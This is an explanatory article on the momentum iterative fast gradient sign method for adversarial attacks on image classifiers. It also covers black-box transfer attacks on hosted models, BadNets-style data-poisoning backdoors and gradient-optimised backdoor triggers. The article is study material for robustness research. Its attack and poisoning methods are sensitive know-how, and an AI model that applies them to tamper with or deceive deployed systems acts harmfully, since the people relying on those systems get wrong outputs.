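# Momentum iterative gradient-sign attacks and their use in optimising backdoor triggers

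## Adversarial inputs, backdoors and gradient-sign steps

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) computes small changes to an input that make a trained neural network give a wrong output, or one that an attacker has chosen. Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) and tested it on image classifiers. Each step follows the sign of a running sum of gradients, whereas earlier methods of the same family used only the latest gradient. Researchers have since used the same update to design triggers for backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger.

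An input altered in this way is called an adversarial input or, in most papers, an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Some of their evidence came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and the gradient supplies a direction.

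### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of n pixel values, and computes a probability for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities also depend on the network's weights θ, which are learned during training.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers this loss over many labelled examples. The backpropagation algorithm computes how fast J changes with each weight, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces J.

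Backpropagation can also compute how fast J changes as each *input* coordinate changes. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry per pixel, and a large positive entry means that brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss quickly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits θ from its notation because the weights are fixed.

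*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines both operations in one expression. An inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each input that raises the loss most, and an outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The inner problem is an attack, and solving it together with the outer problem is adversarial training, a common defence in which the network learns from adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones.

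### The best single step in a box

Without a limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a boat. The standard formulation therefore sets a perturbation budget ε:

maximise J(x*, y) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The constraint lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε, so the permitted inputs form an n-dimensional box centred on x. The severity of a given ε depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image in that network's units. For MNIST they used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white, arguing that people can still read digits altered that much.

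The loss of a deep network is a complicated function, and no formula gives its maximum over the box. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with its linear approximation near x. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) and η for the perturbation. Then

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Each coordinate contributes its own term, and the box constrains each coordinate separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full permitted size. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

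x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

To first order, each coordinate adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so the total gain is ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For example, if g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the best step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted gain is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. The third coordinate moves as far as the first although its gradient entry is a fifth as large, so the step does not point along the gradient. The angle between the two directions depends on the number of dimensions. The sign vector gives the best step because the budget limits each coordinate separately. If the budget limited the step's Euclidean length instead, the best step would follow the gradient.

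The formula also shows why small changes can add up. If a linear model has n weights with average magnitude m, its score shifts by εmn. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 3.92, although no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging point in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. A deep maxout network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM images at the same ε.

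Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these results that adversarial inputs exist *because* networks behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this explanation. It examined networks that are linear within separate regions of the input space, and found that a clean input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions. The networks were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The derivation of the FGSM step still holds, since it needs the linear approximation to be accurate only close to x, but a gradient measured at x can be a poor guide at the far side of the box.

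### Several smaller steps

The natural remedy is to take a shorter step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues proposed this under the name "basic iterative method"; Dong and colleagues, like much of the later literature, call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, it computes

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size. The clipping operation returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the box, and also keeps it within the valid range of pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and for ε = 16 their rule gives 20 steps. Dong and colleagues describe an alternative: fix the number of steps T in advance and set α = ε/T, so that the steps together cannot leave the box.

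Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the Inception v3 network. One-step FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget ε, but raising ε had little further effect until it passed 32. The iterative method did better at every ε below 48, with perturbations that left the content of the picture intact.

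Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related to I-FGSM, and the literature does not always distinguish the two names. Each PGD iteration takes a gradient step and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest point that the budget allows. When the budget is an L∞ box, projection and clipping are the same operation, which is why Mądry and colleagues call multi-step FGSM "essentially" PGD. The practical difference is that I-FGSM starts at the clean input, while Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the box, so an attacker can run it many times from different points and keep the best result.

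Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They presented this as a conjecture, and their evidence came from two small image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

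Stronger optimisation can show that a defence is less robust than it seemed. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM but 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD with the same perturbation limit. They also point to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% on FGSM images at a limit of ε = 0.7. An attacker could turn every image uniformly grey within that limit, so the figure reflected the weakness of the attack.

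### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack tries to make the network predict a particular class c. The attacker computes the loss with respect to c instead of the true class and takes steps to reduce it, so the sign in front of α changes from plus to minus. Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted version because many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are similar, and an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Their version targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Neither the untargeted nor the targeted attack is guaranteed to succeed. The algorithm returns the final input whether or not the network misclassifies it.

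All these methods need ∇ₓJ, so the attacker must have a copy of the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the target, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the target's outputs. Dong and colleagues use a stricter black-box setting that allows no queries to the target.

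A black-box attacker can still use gradients by computing them on a different model, the surrogate, and hoping that the adversarial input also works on the target, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their first experiments, but the rates varied widely. Inputs computed on one linear MNIST classifier caused an 87.1% error rate on another that differed only in a training setting. Between their two networks with hidden layers, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Some of the apparent transfer was just the target's ordinary error, since one model with a 22.7% error rate on transferred inputs already misclassified 21.2% of its clean training images.

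Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can build a surrogate by querying the target. They sent synthetic inputs to a remote classifier, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute network on the pairs. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial inputs computed on the substitute. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues also found that the gradients of substitute and target were correlated, which is one possible explanation for why a step that raises the substitute's loss tends to raise the target's. An attacker who trains a surrogate on independent data has less control, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes such an attacker as relying somewhat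 on luck.

I-FGSM fools the model that supplies the gradients more often than FGSM does, but its adversarial examples transfer less well to other models. Dong and colleagues added momentum to reduce this trade-off.

### Planting a backdoor

The attacks described so far target a model that the attacker has not tampered with. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers an attacker who supplies the model. Its simplest example again uses MNIST. The attacker copies some of the training images, brightens a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gives the copies a false label, so that a 1 with the bright patch is labelled 5, for instance. A network trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged set learns to recognise digits, because most of the images are correctly labelled, but it also learns to output the false label when the patch is present.

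The patch can be as small as one pixel. Gu and colleagues tested a single-pixel trigger with all 90 pairings of a true digit and a false label, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the false label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, so a user who checked the network on clean test images would have found nothing wrong.

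They repeated the attack on a detector of American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the detector without the backdoor, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 82.9%, against 88.3%.

Poisoning the training data is one of several ways to plant a backdoor. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, distinguish attackers who can alter only the training data from attackers who control the whole training process, as a contractor might. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also includes attacks that use malicious code or edit the weights directly. Some triggers, like the patch, overwrite part of the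 input, while others add a faint pattern across all of it.

An adversarial input and a triggered input can look alike, since both are ordinary inputs with something added. To make an adversarial input, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model and is limited to the weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor attacker changes the model first, then needs the trigger to be present in the input when the model is used. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as exploiting bugs in non-malicious models, whereas their own attack introduces the fault. Unlike an adversarial change, a backdoor trigger can be almost any pattern, because training teaches the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues chose theirs by hand and needed no input gradient.

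That freedom also lets an attacker optimise the trigger. Models learn some patterns as triggers more easily than others, and an attacker with access to gradients can search for such patterns with the same sign steps that produce adversarial inputs. This makes the distinction between backdoors and adversarial inputs harder to draw, especially since a single "universal" perturbation can mislead an unmodified model on many different inputs.

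### Measuring success

A backdoor has to meet two tests. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it should stay close to that of an honest model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For a targeted backdoor, *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines it as

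ASR = P( ŷ(T(x)) = c | y ≠ c ),

where T applies the trigger, ŷ is the model's answer and c is the target class. The condition y ≠ c leaves out inputs that belong to the target class already. It is easy to overlook, and *SoK* divides activations by all triggered inputs without mentioning it. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor at all would score 10% if the count included the target class, and zero if it did not.

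Tasks other than classification need their own criterion for attack success. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) extends ASR to object detection as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the desired misbehaviour occurs, such as a missed object. Such a rate depends on how a study distinguishes misbehaviour from ordinary error.

A backdoor test also needs a control, since a trigger can cause errors in a model that has no backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that adding a yellow square to signs lowered the average accuracy of a detector with no backdoor by eight percentage points, from 90.0% to 82.0%. With a backdoor that sent triggered signs to random wrong classes, accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor accounts for most of the drop.

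## How the momentum iterative method works

The running sum that distinguishes MI-FGSM from I-FGSM requires storing one extra array the size of the input, but no additional gradient calculations. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) timed ten iterations of both methods on ResNet-34, an image classifier. I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds and MI-FGSM took 20.9, with almost identical memory use.

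### The algorithm line by line

The attacker supplies a classifier with loss J, a clean input x with its correct label y, a budget ε, a number of iterations T and a decay factor μ. The algorithm that Dong and colleagues give then comes down to four lines:

1. α = ε/T
2. g₀ = 0 and x₀ = x
3. gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁
4. xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Lines 3 and 4 repeat T times to produce x_T. Here g stands for the running sum, whereas in the derivation of FGSM it stood for a single gradient.

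Line 1 uses the same step-size rule as Dong and colleagues' version of I-FGSM, and this rule keeps the result inside the box without clipping. A coordinate reaches the edge of the box only if all T of its steps have the same sign. The rule does not keep pixel values in their valid range, since a step can still push a white pixel above 255. Later descriptions of the algorithm, including the one by Wiyatno and colleagues, add clipping to line 4.

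The rule also forces the attacker to choose T in advance, a drawback that Tao and colleagues (2025) point out. An attacker who plans ten steps and stops after five has used at most half the budget, and an eleventh step could move the image outside the box. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, give the usual settings as ε = 16, α = 1.6 and T = 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, which follow the rule exactly. For targeted attacks they keep the same ε and α but run 300 iterations. Without clipping, those steps could move a pixel by 480 levels, thirty times the budget, so clipping is necessary there.

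Line 2 starts the search at the clean input and sets the accumulated gradient to zero. The first step is therefore the same as in I-FGSM, because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change its signs, and momentum can make a difference only from the second step. GI-FGSM, a variant in the review by Wang and colleagues, takes several larger steps beforehand so that the main attack starts with a gradient already accumulated.

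Line 3 divides the gradient by its L₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and adds the result to the running sum. After the division, these absolute values add up to 1, however steep the loss was at that point. Dong and colleagues introduced the division because they noticed that the scale of the gradients varied between iterations. Without it, one very large gradient could determine the sign of the sum for several steps. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the sum as accumulating the directions of the gradients and ignoring their raw size.

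Dong and colleagues say that any other norm would also work. For example, dividing by the mean absolute entry multiplies every term of the sum by n, the number of coordinates, so the signs stay the same. Dividing by the Euclidean length can change the signs because it gives relatively more weight to gradients spread over many coordinates, but it still prevents steep iterations from dominating.

The other job of line 3 is to weight the past. Write ĝₜ for the normalised gradient that enters at step t. Then

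gₜ = ĝₜ + μĝₜ₋₁ + μ²ĝₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗ⁻¹ĝ₁.

When the decay factor μ is 0, only the newest term remains and the method is I-FGSM. When μ is between 0 and 1, older gradients get less weight. When μ is 1, the value Dong and colleagues used in their main experiments, the sum gives all past normalised gradients equal weight, so the name "decay factor" is slightly misleading.

Line 4 keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the sum, so a coordinate whose sum is barely above zero moves as far as one where every gradient had the same sign.

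### A worked example with two coordinates

In this example, ε = 8, T = 4 and μ = 1, so α = 2. The four gradients are (4, 1), (−1, 3), (−6, 2) and (2, 2). The table gives positions as displacements from the clean input.

| Step | Gradient | Normalised gradient | Running sum | MI-FGSM position | I-FGSM position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (0.55, 0.95) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |
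| 3 | (−6, 2) | (−0.75, 0.25) | (−0.2, 1.2) | (2, 6) | (−2, 6) |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.7) | (4, 8) | (0, 8) |

The second coordinate has a positive gradient throughout, so both methods move it to the edge of the box. They differ in the first coordinate at step 2, where I-FGSM reverses direction because the gradient entry is −1, while MI-FGSM continues in the same direction because its accumulated sum is still positive. At step 3, the negative entry is large enough to reverse both. MI-FGSM ends at (4, 8) and I-FGSM at (0, 8).

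Normalisation changes the result in this example. With raw gradients, the running sums would be (4, 1), (3, 4), (−3, 6) and (−1, 8). The −6 in the third gradient would keep the first coordinate's sum negative at the last step, so MI-FGSM would finish at (0, 8), the same point as I-FGSM.

The example holds the gradients fixed for illustration. In a real attack, each method computes its gradient at its own current position, so after step 2 the two methods would be at different points and would compute different gradients.

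Momentum can also make an individual step less effective. To first order, a step along the sign of the current gradient increases the loss more than any other step in the box, so a step that departs from it must gain less. At step 2, I-FGSM moves by (−2, 2), for a predicted increase in the loss of (−2)(−1) + (2)(3) = 8, while MI-FGSM moves by (2, 2), for a predicted increase of 4. Any advantage of MI-FGSM has to come from later steps or from models other than the one that supplied the gradients.

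### Comparison with heavy-ball momentum

The idea of accumulating gradients comes from Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method of 1964, a general technique for optimisation. Written for maximisation, as in the 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, it is

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ), xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁.

Heavy-ball momentum works like a ball whose inertia carries it through small bumps and shallow dips that would stop a lighter one. The method has no normalisation or sign step, so the size of each move depends on the size of the accumulated gradient sum. If the gradient keeps a constant value h, the sum grows towards h/(1 − μ), and with μ = 0.9 the steps become up to ten times as long as they would be without momentum. Momentum can therefore speed up the search as well as steady it.

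MI-FGSM's steps do not grow when successive gradients agree. Each coordinate moves by exactly α whenever its accumulated sum is non-zero, and the sum determines only the direction. This also explains why μ = 1 is a workable setting. In the heavy-ball method, it would remove all friction, and the steps would grow without limit under a constant gradient. The sign function prevents this in MI-FGSM by capping the step size.

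With the raw gradients from the example and μ = 1, the four heavy-ball steps add up to (3, 19) times the step size. The second coordinate therefore moves more than six times as far as the first, compared with twice as far in MI-FGSM. Heavy-ball steps would also need a separate operation to keep them within the budget, because the update doesn't limit their size.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, rewrite the sign step to show how the two methods are related. For any non-zero coordinate i of the sum,

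α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ,

so MI-FGSM is a heavy-ball step in which every coordinate has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. At step 3 of the example these step sizes are 2/0.2 = 10 for the first coordinate and 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 for the second. The effective step size is largest where the evidence for either direction is weakest, which is one reason why sign methods need not settle at a maximum.

### Variants of the sum and of the step

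Many later attacks keep line 4 and change the gradient that enters the sum. NI-FGSM, based on Nesterov's method, a relative of heavy-ball momentum, computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, at xₜ + αμgₜ in the notation of Wang and colleagues. The choice of norm, harmless in the basic method, matters here. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so after L₁ normalisation the average absolute entry of a gradient is below 0.00001, and the look-ahead point is almost the same as the current point. For looking ahead to have much effect, an implementation has to scale the sum up, for instance by dividing by the mean absolute entry.

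VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient by the difference between the average gradient in a neighbourhood of the current point and the gradient at that point. EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points along the previous gradient direction. Both need more gradient calculations per step than MI-FGSM.

Other variants replace the sign function. AdaMI, from a 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, divides each coordinate of the running sum by the square root of a moving average of its squared values. If the average covers only the current step, the division leaves just the sign, and AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM. AdaMI's step size also shrinks with the iteration number instead of depending on T, so the attacker can stop or continue at any point. In MDCS-MI, from *The Power of Decaying Steps*, the factor that multiplies each coordinate of the sum can decrease over time but never increase.

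### How long the sum remembers

A running sum helps when a change in the gradient is temporary but hurts when the change lasts. Suppose the gradient for one coordinate is +1 for five steps and −1 from then on. I-FGSM reverses direction at the first −1. With μ = 1, the sum is 5 after the first five steps and takes five gradients of −1 to fall to 0. The coordinate doesn't move on that step because the sign of 0 is 0, and the step becomes negative only at the sixth −1.

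With μ = 0.9, the accumulated sum is about 4.10 after five gradients of +1. Four gradients of −1 then take it to 2.69, 1.42, 0.28 and −0.75, so the step reverses at the fourth.

Momentum can delay MI-FGSM's response to a change in the gradient's sign by several steps, which is long for an attack that usually runs for ten. If the first five gradients are +1 and the other five are −1, MI-FGSM with μ = 1 takes nine steps upwards and none on the tenth, ending at 0.9ε. I-FGSM ends where it began because its five steps up and five steps down cancel.

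The number of opposite gradients needed to reverse a step also depends on how many earlier gradients shared the same sign. When μ is 0.5 or less, one opposite gradient of the same size is always enough, because the discounted sum of all the earlier ones stays smaller than that gradient. At μ = 0.9, seven are enough after a run of any length. At μ = 1 the number has no upper limit, and a run of 100 takes 101 opposite gradients to reverse. Clipping does not shorten the delay, because it changes the input but not the sum. In a targeted attack of 300 steps with μ = 1, a pixel can reach the edge of the box after ten steps while its sum continues to grow.

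Values of μ above 1 give older gradients more weight than newer ones. With μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 at the tenth step, and the nine later ones have a combined weight of 511. As μ rises further, the first gradient comes to determine the sign of every step, and T steps of size ε/T in that direction add up to one FGSM step. The method therefore ranges from I-FGSM at μ = 0 to FGSM at very large μ.

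Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with ε = 16 and ten iterations on Inception v3. Success against three other networks rose until μ was about 1, then fell. Later papers, including *The Power of Decaying Steps*, build on the same update, but the best μ may differ with the model, budget and number of steps.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) varied μ and found a similar peak for two related attacks, in which a misclassification counts as a failure. At μ = 0, white-box success rates were 81% for the sign form and 64% for a form without the sign function. Both reached 99% at μ = 1. At μ = 1.4, the sign form still succeeded in 95% of cases, while the other fell to 51%. The sign form was much less sensitive to a badly chosen μ in that test, but these attacks have a different aim from MI-FGSM, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

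### Targeted attacks and Euclidean budgets

MI-FGSM becomes a targeted attack in the same way as I-FGSM. Line 3 accumulates the normalised gradients of J(xₜ, c), where c is the chosen class, and line 4 becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Only the step changes sign, because reversing the gradients in the sum as well would cancel the change and raise the loss again. The equation printed in Dong and colleagues' paper has the loss in the numerator of the sum where the gradient should be. This is evidently a slip, since the loss is a single number and the numerator must be a vector. The update also works on a trigger pattern instead of a whole input, provided that the loss has a gradient with respect to the pattern.

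For a Euclidean budget, Dong and colleagues divide the sum by its length instead of taking its sign:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂.

This form is called MI-FGM, without the S for "sign". Every step has length α = ε/T, so T steps cannot move the input further than ε from its starting point. With the gradients and settings of the two-coordinate example, MI-FGM ends at about (3.0, 6.2), a distance of 6.8 from the start. Coordinates with larger sums move further, so the step preserves information about magnitude.

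The same ε allows changes of very different sizes under the L∞ and L2 budgets. Changing each of n coordinates by 16 gives a change of Euclidean length 16√n, the L2 budget Dong and colleagues chose for their untargeted MI-FGM experiments. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, this is about 8,300. The L2 ball of this radius contains the whole L∞ box with ε = 16 and also permits much larger changes to individual pixels. A higher success rate for MI-FGM than for MI-FGSM would therefore be little evidence that its update is better.

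### Attacking several models at once

An ensemble attack uses several surrogate models together to compute one adversarial input. The attacker hopes that a perturbation that causes all of them to err exploits a property they share, and that an unseen target model shares it too. MI-FGSM follows the gradient of a single loss, so the attacker has to decide at what stage to combine the models' outputs.

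A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Give each of K models a non-negative weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. Write lₖ for the logits of model k and pₖ for the probability it assigns to the correct class y. The attacker can then average at three places:

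- Logits: J = −log softmax(Σ wₖlₖ)ᵧ
- Probabilities: J = −log(Σ wₖpₖ)
- Losses: J = −Σ wₖ log pₖ

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) describes all three methods, attributing the averaging of probabilities to Liu and colleagues and the other two to Dong and colleagues. Dong and colleagues preferred the logit version because it fooled held-out models most often in their tests. Their winning untargeted entry in a 2017 competition combined the logits of eight networks, seven with equal weights and one with a quarter of that weight.

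Suppose two models with equal weights choose between two classes. Model A still gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, while model B's probability has already fallen to 0.10. Each model's margin is the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. The versions differ in how fast the joint loss rises as each margin shrinks.

| What the attacker averages | Response to model A's margin | Response to model B's margin |
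|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| Logits | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The input already fools model B but not model A. Averaging the models' losses makes the joint loss ninety times as sensitive to B as to A. Averaging their probabilities reduces the factor to about nine. Averaging their logits makes the joint loss equally sensitive to both models, because it then depends only on their combined margin.

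*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) derives the gradients for the general case and gives two reasons for preferring logits. When the attacker averages logits or probabilities, the gradient passed back through each model also depends on the outputs of the others, which does not happen with averaged losses. Averaging logits also produces a stronger gradient. The second reason matters little for MI-FGSM, since line 3 divides out the overall size of the gradient. The relative sizes of the models' contributions to the gradient can still change the step.

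Equal responses to the logits do not guarantee that balance, because a model whose logits change much faster with the input than another's can still dominate the joint gradient. *TREND* (2020) calls this problem gradient domination. The normalisation in MI-FGSM doesn't help, because the attacker applies it after combining the models, so it evens out the gradient's scale across iterations but not across models. *TREND* proposes taking the sign of each model's gradient and then averaging the signs, or using only the directions on which all the models agree.

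The attack can also target one model at each iteration. *Bag of Tricks* ranks this above all three forms of averaging when the number of iterations is limited. With momentum, each step still uses information from several models, because the running sum retains the gradients of the models attacked earlier. Each iteration also needs only one gradient calculation, whereas an ensemble of K models needs K.

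## Does momentum make attacks transfer, and why?

Adding momentum to I-FGSM makes its adversarial inputs transfer better between image classifiers. In the original experiments, momentum roughly doubled the success rate against networks other than the surrogate, and later groups obtained similar gains. It is less certain why momentum helps, because the proposed explanations predict much the same results.

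### The original experiments

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images with a budget of ε = 16 on a 0–255 pixel scale. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each ran for 10 steps, and MI-FGSM used μ = 1. They tested seven networks. Four had ordinary training (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152), and three had ensemble adversarial training, in which a network also learns from adversarial inputs computed on other models. All seven classified the clean images correctly, so mistakes on clean images could not inflate the success rates.

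The table gives success rates, in per cent, for adversarial inputs computed on Inception v3. The last column gives results against an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet v2-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
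| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time but did worse than FGSM on every other network. MI-FGSM matched I-FGSM on Inception v3 and did better than both I-FGSM and FGSM on the other networks.

The pattern held when Dong and colleagues computed the inputs on each of the other three normally trained networks. They tested 24 pairings of a surrogate with a different target. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all 24, and its rate was more than double I-FGSM's in 20 of them. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of images cannot explain a gap of 26 points.

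The gains against the adversarially trained networks were proportionally large but small in absolute terms. The best attack on the network in the last column succeeded 15.7% of the time, and it used the normally trained version of the same architecture as the surrogate.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the comparison while testing their own new attacks. Both used 1,000 ImageNet validation images and the same ε, μ and number of steps as Dong and colleagues. The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, for attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4.

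| Study | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | 32.1 | 27.5 | 54.3 |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 25.7 | 20.3 | 44.5 |

MI-FGSM's transfer success rate is about double I-FGSM's in each study. However, MI-FGSM's rate varies by almost ten percentage points between studies, which is more than the improvement reported in many later papers. A new attack therefore needs to be compared with MI-FGSM on the same images and networks.

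Yin and colleagues also tested PGD with a random start. It fooled Inception v3 on 99.8% of the images but transferred to Inception v4 on only 18.9%, less often than I-FGSM, so the random start did not help transfer in this test.

### More steps, larger budgets and ensembles

With a single step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both identical to FGSM. Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, with ε = 16 and Inception v3 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's success against the other normally trained networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Extra steps made the adversarial inputs from I-FGSM more specific to the surrogate, and momentum largely prevented this.

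Another test varied ε from 1 to 40 with the step size fixed at 1, so a larger ε also meant more steps. The success rate against ResNet v2-152 rose roughly in proportion to ε for all three attacks, but fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using momentum could therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller ε.

Ensembles of surrogates improved transfer further. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three normally trained networks and tested the resulting attacks on the fourth, again with ε = 16 and 10 steps. With Inception v3 held out, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of the images, I-FGSM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. With ResNet v2-152 held out, the rates were 35.9%, 43.5% and 69.6%. I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in all of these ensemble tests, although it had usually transferred worse with a single surrogate. Momentum mattered more than whether logits or probabilities were averaged. With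 Inception v3 held out, averaging probabilities instead of logits lowered MI-FGSM's rate from 87.9% to 83.3%.

To attack the adversarially trained targets, Dong and colleagues used ensembles of six networks and 20 steps, still with ε = 16. MI-FGSM fooled one held-out, adversarially trained Inception v3 on 40.3% of the images, against 18.7% for I-FGSM and 15.0% for FGSM. It fooled the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 23.3%.

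Each of those ensembles contained the other two adversarially trained networks, which might have made the attack stronger. Results from Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that these networks added little. They used MI-FGSM with 10 steps and four normally trained surrogates, and obtained success rates of 39.7%, 35.5% and 23.8% on the three adversarially trained targets, compared with 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% for Dong and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the studies used different images, ResNets and numbers of steps.

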